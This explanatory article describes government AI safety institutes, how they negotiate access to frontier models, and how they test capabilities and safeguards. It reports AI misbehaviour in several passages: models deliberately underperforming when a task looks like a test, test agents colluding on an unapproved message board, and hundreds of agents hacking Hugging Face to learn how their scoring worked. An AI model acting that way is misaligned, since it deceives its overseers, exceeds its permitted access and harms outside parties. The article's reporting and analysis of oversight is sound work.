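# Government institutes that test AI safety methods and spread them to developers

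## What government AI safety institutes are and why they exist

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI and works on safety practice, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and the European Union gave similar work to an office that also enforces its AI law. All of these bodies start at a disadvantage because private companies build and own the most capable AI systems and know far more about them than any ministry does.

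### Models, developers and safety methods

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI products did a single job, such as sorting photographs. Because models keep improving, last year's frontier model may be an ordinary product today. An example from late 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer thezvi called the latest frontier model in *AI #197*.

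Developers are the companies and groups that train AI models, as distinct from the many firms that only use them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are among the best known. China has its own, including Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it without the company's help. To train a model, a developer runs a learning program over a vast amount of text and other data, and the program adjusts billions of these numbers until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so most of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from trying it out.

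A safety method is any technique or procedure meant to reduce harm from a model. The term covers some very different things.

Alignment methods are meant to make the model itself pursue what its developers and users intend. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method's weakness is that people can prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

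A safeguard leaves the dangerous ability in place and is meant to stop people from using it. A developer might run a filter that reads each request and answer and blocks those about making a pathogen more infectious. Anyone who gets around the filter can still use the ability, so developers often give government testers a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, as *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports of the US institute.

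A company procedure changes what the developer's staff do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) summarises several examples from the US institute's 2024 draft guidance on misuse: listing the main kinds of threat, defining thresholds of risk, and protecting the model from theft. A company that sets its threshold before testing begins will find it harder to explain away a bad result just before a launch.

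### Funder, tester, adviser, regulator

Governments can play four roles here, and people easily confuse them because one body often plays several.

A research funder pays scientists and doesn't have to work with commercial models itself. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is mainly a funder. A tester runs experiments on the models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. An adviser writes guidance that developers are free to ignore. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, did this in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, which it described as a voluntary resource (NIST, 2023). A regulator can give companies orders and penalise them for refusing.

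The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, says it tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers, and has more than £15 million for grants. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff found something alarming in an unreleased model, the company developing it would still decide what to do.

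In the United States, one agency both tests the safety of cars and sets the rules for them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in them, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, a comparison the Associated Press drew in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither the British nor the American AI institute can set rules for AI, and neither has a legal right to test AI systems.

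### The case for a public body

The economic argument is that much safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to keep from people who have not paid. Suppose a better test for dangerous behaviour would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of five developers £4 million. The total saving would be £20 million, so the work is worth doing. But a developer paying for it alone would lose £6 million, so each would do better to wait for a rival to develop it. A firm has reason to invest only when its own benefit exceeds the cost, even if the combined benefit to everyone is much larger. That combined benefit includes safer models for members of the public who never buy the product, which no company counts in its accounts.

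The British founding paper contains a practical version of this argument. The institute was to concentrate on research that neither academics nor companies were taking forward. The paper also described competition law and worries about intellectual property as obstacles to sharing between firms. A public body could act as a trusted go-between. This rationale does not include an estimate of how much useful work companies leave undone. Developers do publish some safety research, and the same paper noted that such research was becoming more common in universities. The public-good argument is strongest for work whose benefits are widely spread and hard to sell, such as shared tests, and weaker for work that also improves a product.

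A hospital or bank choosing between two models can compare price and speed, but it has no good way to compare how carefully each company looked for dangerous behaviour. A company therefore can't charge more for being careful. The UK government observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that developers' safety research followed no common standard. Public testing is one remedy, and private auditing is another. METR, a private research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can copy themselves and act without people, and Apollo Research in London looks for deceptive behaviour. Government testers have the advantage of official status, which Araujo and colleagues think has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses a government may face stronger measures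 later.

Competition can also discourage developers from adopting safety methods. An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer; the EA Forum defines it more narrowly, as the additional cost of making AI aligned relative to unaligned AI. For example, a filter might add half a second to each reply and turn away some legitimate chemistry students. If only one company installs it, some customers move to a rival, but if every company does, none of them is at a disadvantage. So a developer may hold back from a method that it would accept as a common rule.

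The researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways to deal with the alignment tax, meaning the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an AI system aligned. People can get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. Or they can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. An institute without legal powers can do a good deal to reduce the tax through research, but much less to get developers to accept it. The tax can also be zero or negative. Training on human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, and developers adopted it for commercial reasons. Competition discourages developers only from using methods that carry a tax, and how many of the important methods do is an open question.

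The final argument for government institutes is that they can draw on classified knowledge. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and states classify much of that knowledge. The British founding paper claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. In the US, a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) connects the institute with specialists from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST. Edwards reported that the institute's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

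This is probably the hardest argument to answer, but it supports state involvement in only a few kinds of test. It also doesn't settle which part of the state should run them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's description of itself under its present name, gives the institute the lead on *unclassified* evaluations, with other agencies as partners.

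### The case against

Sceptics can argue that developers know more about their systems than government teams do. A developer has the training data, the records of failed experiments and the engineers who built the system, while a government team has limited time with a finished or nearly finished model. Even the British institute's founding paper described developers as having the technical means to fix problems.

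An outside tester that knows less overall than the company can still be useful if it looks where the company did not. According to a 2026 article by a Google public policy fellow, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. The article says these would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. A vulnerability here is a way past the model's safeguards, and getting past a safeguard is still a long way from having a working weapon. But OpenAI had every reason to find these vulnerabilities itself and had not fixed them before the institute looked.

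Another worry is that institutes move too slowly, and the American record gives this some support. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford who worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025, describes its early history in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). The government announced the institute in November 2023, chose a director in February 2024 and hired Reich, Christiano and several others in April. Its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came in August. Nine months is quick for a new public body, but AI companies can release several generations of model in that time. The delay can shrink once a team is in place. CEPA's article reports that UK AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, within a week of getting access to it.

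Official testing can also give false comfort, and the institutes' own people have been the frankest critics on this point. Reich said the companies agreed to the arrangement so readily because they could credibly say they were "not grading our own homework" and because it gave them some protection against liability if a disaster came. He worried that outsiders would start to see the institute as a safety certification agency, when it ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and did not assess ordinary uses. The British institute similarly stated in its founding paper that it would not designate any system as safe, since evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. But most people who read a company's press release don't see that disclaimer, and they can take a mention of government testing as certification even if the company never claims it.

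Public testing can still be useful despite these limits, but its value depends on how precisely the institute reports what it tested and on whether anyone other than the developer can read the results.

### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies. According to Reich, these included access to new models for testing before release, so someone had to design and run the tests.

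In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In the institute's founding paper, the government described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

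The United States announced its institute at the same summit, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would be part of NIST. It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to run tests. NIST also invited companies, universities and civil society groups to join a consortium and contribute expertise, data or models. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024.

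Araujo and colleagues compared the bodies of seven jurisdictions in October 2024 and treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". They found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three had the same core functions of research, standards and cooperation with other countries and with industry, and evaluations were part of each function. Araujo and colleagues saw the lack of legal power as an advantage because it spared the institutes heavy bureaucracy and political fights. This is in slight tension with their point about access, because if companies cooperate partly for fear of stronger measures, some other part of the state has to be able to impose those measures.

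The institutes fit the same description but differed greatly in practice. Only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then. The US institute had detailed plans and showed some signs of work under way, while the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' tests. The institutes' common traits are weak evidence that the model works, because Japan and the US had both followed the British example closely. Araujo and colleagues also recorded critics' complaints that the institutes specialised too narrowly, overlapped with existing standards bodies, and were close enough to industry to cast doubt on their impartiality.

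The British institute's scope then narrowed further. The founding paper had listed societal impacts, including bias and discrimination, among its four early priorities. After the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, a minister told the UK Parliament that its work did not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and cited chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Reich, speaking that March, considered the new name a matter of branding. The minister's list suggests that somewhat more than the branding changed, though the institute still studies how AI systems influence people's views.

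In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its present name includes "Super Intelligence". This fits a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Executive Gov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reported.

### The main bodies in late 2026

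The rows for the EU, Japan, Singapore and Canada are based on the survey by Araujo and colleagues, so they describe 2024 and details may have changed since.

| Body | Parent body | Legal powers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | None to regulate; access depends on agreement | Tests frontier models; researches safeguards and alignment |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None to regulate; voluntary agreements | Tests for national security risks; helps industry write voluntary standards |
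| EU AI Office | European Commission | Regulates under the EU's AI Act | Oversees general-purpose models; codes of practice and evaluations |
| Japan AISI | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Surveys safety work, examines test methods, prepares standards |
| South Korea's institute | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Founding member of the 2024 international network |
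| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | An existing public body that took on the role in 2024 | None | Research |
| Canada's institute | Federal government; department not confirmed | None | Evaluations |
| Chinese AI Safety Network | No single ministry; weak government links in 2024 | None known | Brings together Chinese organisations that work on safety |

The British government's website lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own site still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government website's listing seems more accurate, since the Cabinet Office was the lead publisher of *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, a joint release with the institute in October 2026.

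CAISI has a broader job than its British counterpart. NIST also asks it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while the British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's article. The first figure counts evaluations and the second counts models, and neither measures how thorough the tests were. By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

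China is the hardest case to classify. CEPA's article includes it among the countries that have founded an institute since 2024. Araujo and colleagues doubted whether the network's listed projects were its own or work that its members would have done anyway. Official influence on testing was easier to see in TC260, a national standards committee that published guidance on checking the output of generative AI. The guidance covers ethnic discrimination, trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. In it, the committee also asks companies to pay attention to longer-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves.

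The British entry under legal powers may also change. When ministers promised new protections on 12 October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever those companies are based.

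## How a public institute gets access to privately owned models

An institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs access from the company that owns it. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, but the British and American institutes have to negotiate. The terms they accept determine much of what their tests can find.

### What the two sides agree

Access usually starts with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what each side intends to do. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025 and now called CAISSI) signed one each with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release and work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. NIST announced no penalty for a company that sent a model late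 or not at all.

The company then has to supply a particular version of the model. Developers often keep training a model and adjusting its filters until shortly before launch, so testers may receive a different version from the one the public gets. Suppose an early version refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with malware, and the company retrains it because it refuses too many legitimate programmers. The figure of 95 then no longer applies to the product. Testers can repeat a few tests on the final version if the company sends it and they have time.

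Outside testers often have little time with a model. In September 2026, the private institute METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's computers. METR (2026) used five tasks, called its evaluation preliminary, and did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Besides the tests themselves, the ten days must leave time for testers to work out whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in their own set-up, and for the company to fix any problems they find.

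Confidentiality terms limit what testers can disclose. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If such a contract defines "confidential" broadly, the company can keep an awkward result private without disputing it.

The right to publish can also be shared. METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 tests that appeared in Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the American agreements of 2024 did not provide for any public transparency on testing, so the institute and the companies could decide case by case what to release.

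### A ladder of access

Depth of access means how much of a model and its surroundings a tester can see or change. It can be ranked in seven levels, although real arrangements skip some of them.

At the lowest level of access, testers use the model as a customer would, through a chat window or an API. This is enough to check the safeguards that the public will encounter. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that attempts to get round its restrictions had drawn out "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. But when a model refuses a question about a pathogen, it is hard to tell with this access whether it has no useful information or has a great deal that a filter blocked.

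Testers can separate those two cases if the company switches the safeguards off, as developers often do for the US institute. They can then estimate what someone could get from the model after stealing it or defeating its filters. This testing doesn't show how hard the filters are to defeat, so a full assessment needs tests with the safeguards on and off.

The third level of access is visible reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. With the full text, testers can check whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it had written that the task looked like a test and that it should do badly. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than suspicious reasoning, since a model can leave out whatever led to its answer.

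Permission to retrain the model helps testers find abilities that it doesn't show when asked. Testers collect some worked examples of a dangerous task, train the model further on them and test it again. If its score jumps from 10% to 70% after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along. If the score doesn't rise, the testers may have done the retraining badly, and a better-funded attacker might succeed. Testers can also measure how little retraining it takes to remove the model's refusals, which matters if customers can retrain the model themselves.

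The fifth rung is a copy of the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Testers can then examine the model's internal activity and look for patterns that accompany deception in cases where they already know its answer is false. They can also run the model on their own computers without showing the company their questions. This is useful when the questions are secret, since a detailed list of questions about weapons would show an outsider which steps the government considers hard. Anyone can get this level of access to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. But researchers can still interpret only part of what goes on inside a large model, and the weights don't show how the company trained it or what its staff use it for.

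To investigate the company as well as the model, for instance whether staff saw a warning and carried on, testers need internal records such as training data, logs and the company's own test results. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report along with other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who could only chat with the models would have had little chance of finding that out. The weakness of this kind of access is that the company selects the records, and testers may not know enough to notice that something is missing.

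Staff on site can notice more of these gaps. They can ask a colleague why a file ends in June, or hear about a problem before anyone has written it up. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects such evaluators to follow a model's training and the decisions about its release, and to check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. On-site staff still can't answer a question for which no reliable test exists. They may also come to share the assumptions of the company employees they work beside.

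An evaluator with the highest level of access can still lack something that a lower level includes. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic using company hardware and office space, but the company does not let them see its models' architecture, meaning the design of the network that the weights belong to.

### The voluntary agreements

Outsiders can't easily establish how far developers kept their 2023 promise to the White House to share new models for testing before release. Anthropic worked with the British institute before releasing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as FedScoop reported. In the US, more than a year passed between the first pledges and the first formal agreements, which only two companies signed. The others may still have shared models, since a company can do so without a signed agreement. But because nobody had to publish a record of the testing, outsiders can't count how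 many models each company shared or how early.

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. The institute also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. One stated purpose of the agreements is now to give the government a clear view of international competition in AI. The government, like the companies, can therefore change the terms of access. A new administration can change the purpose of the tests, and a developer that agreed to help study safety may end up helping to compare American and Chinese models.

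According to the same announcement, the institute's completed evaluations included highly capable models that were still unreleased at the time. A voluntary agreement can therefore give an institute access to models that a company never puts on sale, if the company is willing.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave the main testing work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult NIST, but the order does not name NIST's AI institute.

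The agencies had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary procedure with developers.

Under that procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is likely to be covered. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids before attackers can use similar models.

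The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still follow the procedure. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The access comes with protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release. Congress could still create such a system by law.

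In June, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomed the order but pointed to several gaps. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, the researcher Theo Bearman argued that the threshold should also cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. He noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he wanted the final procedure to set clear expectations for how developers must act on the findings. Without such expectations, a developer could still release a model on day 30 after the NSA found a serious problem on day 20.

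The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part. It is unclear how free developers are to decline. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed as an open question whether the procedure would be truly voluntary. The Congressional Research Service noted that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that remembers this may feel pressure to accept an invitation from the NSA.

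The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures the tests would use or the date companies would start. An official said only that the agencies had met their deadline and that talks on next steps were under way, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

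Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on how long the government gets a model and what happens after a bad result. Until the White House publishes those rules, outsiders can't judge whether the framework adds anything to the agreements NIST already had.

### Harm before release

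In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack probably lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had likely been responsible. METR published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

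A review before launch mostly examines what customers could do with a model, but no customer took part in this attack. It resulted from how OpenAI had set up and monitored its own experiment. Government testers who received the same model for a month would have run it in their own set-up. They might have learned that it was good at hacking, but they would have needed OpenAI's internal records or people on site to discover the company's weak isolation. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests that summer, and some of the targets never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

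The same gap is wider for internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it used internally but had not released. In the collection he edited with Brianna Rosen, Joe O'Brien argues that companies may increasingly keep their most capable models to themselves, partly because public release risks misuse and partly because the models speed up the companies' own research. He wants the NSA to test such models whether or not their developers plan to release them. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can already ask about a model under development. But the period of government access ends with a planned release, so if the developer plans none, there is no date to count back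 from.

Getting access after an accident can be slow too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A team with less time might have written its report from the incomplete set.

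### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment within days and spoke of "editorial independence". On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promise to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord also carries no penalties and does not require the results to be published.

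Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying for this work itself, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

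The arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as employee-like. Anthropic staff can talk to the six evaluators much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

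Anthropic gives other evaluators less. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

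SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. METR is the only evaluator in the third, so the independence that Amodei promised in September currently applies to one organisation. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. This is a reasonable precaution against careless errors, but it gives the weakest right to publish to the least established evaluators, who have the most to lose from a dispute with the company.

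OpenAI had not presented its own plan by 19 October, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware).

None of this places government institute staff inside either company. UK AISI is connected indirectly, as a funder of METR, which takes no money from AI companies and has deeper access than any government tester is publicly known to have.

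### What companies hold back, and why

The companies' first reason for limiting access is to protect trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could carry what they learned to a rival, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would protect secrets, but staff would be less likely to describe a problem with a supervisor's representative in the room. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

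Companies often most want to protect the information that evaluators most need. The clearest example is METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR could interview staff and use data on training, computing power and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

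Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He may well be right, but his argument applies only to publishing the evidence, not to showing it in confidence to a second evaluator or to a government institute whose staff are used to keeping secrets.

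Security is a better reason for limiting what evaluators see. Each extra copy of a model's weights could be stolen, and a spy could approach anyone given a login. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding many sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. These risks are a strong reason to keep weights on the company's premises and let evaluators work on them there, but a poor reason to withhold a ten-page internal memo.

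Companies also worry about delay. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly one to two months apart, so a 30-day review before each release could take up half or more of the gap between models. Evaluators can avoid part of that delay if they start during training, as embedded staff can.

A company can narrow or end even generous access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In their work on the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the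 report.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that evaluators who depend on a company for access can still criticize it publicly. While Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, METR reported that his own company had sped up, and it publicly disagreed with the company's view of its early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish these findings, which a company worried about its image would not want in the press. But one cooperative company during two months of intense public attention is a small sample, and allowing publication will be harder when a finding threatens a launch.

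Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to keep it, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. In September more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. For now, only the companies being evaluated can grant evaluators those terms.

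## How to test whether a safety method works

Testers with access to a model can check whether it can do serious harm, whether a safeguard keeps people from using that ability, and whether an alignment method has changed how the model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Each of these needs its own kind of test. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malware may do nothing to stop a model that attacks other people's computers on its own during an ordinary task.

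Institutes have done the most work on dangerous abilities and the least on alignment. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early plan, made safeguards a separate area of testing. But its items closest to alignment were about ability, such as whether a system can copy itself online or deceive people.

Ability is easier to test than alignment because testers can check the answer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and testers can see whether it did. For alignment, testers have to establish what a model will do when it has a chance to misbehave, and UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such tests "still nascent". A model can behave well in a thousand runs and still misbehave in a kind of situation that nobody thought to try. To see what alignment training did, testers also need the model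 from before and after the training, and usually only the developer has both.

### Dangerous abilities

In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, so the institute also built cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to chain many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute limited the model to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models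 read and write. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

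The ranges may soon be of little use for ranking models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated the institute's tests, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish them reliably from stronger models. A developer whose models score this high needs safeguards, which testers have to examine separately.

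### A safeguard evaluation in five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse and a template of questions for developers to answer. For example, a developer could use the procedure to test the safeguards on a model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve. It can turn a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It should also state its assumptions and name the attackers it has in mind, because stopping an amateur with one free account is much easier than stopping a criminal group with a hundred paid ones. Since no filter stops everything, the developer also needs to define "prevent" in a way it can measure.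 It might require, for instance, that a skilled team get no useful help in 100 hours of trying.

The next step is to describe the safeguards. UK AISI groups them by what they do:

- System safeguards stop someone who is already using the model from getting harmful help. Refusal training and filters belong here.
- Access safeguards keep attackers off the system altogether, for example through identity checks.
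- Maintenance safeguards keep the others working, for example through a team that looks for new attacks.

The principles don't cover theft of the model. A developer could satisfy all of them and still lose the model to a thief, who could run it without any filters.

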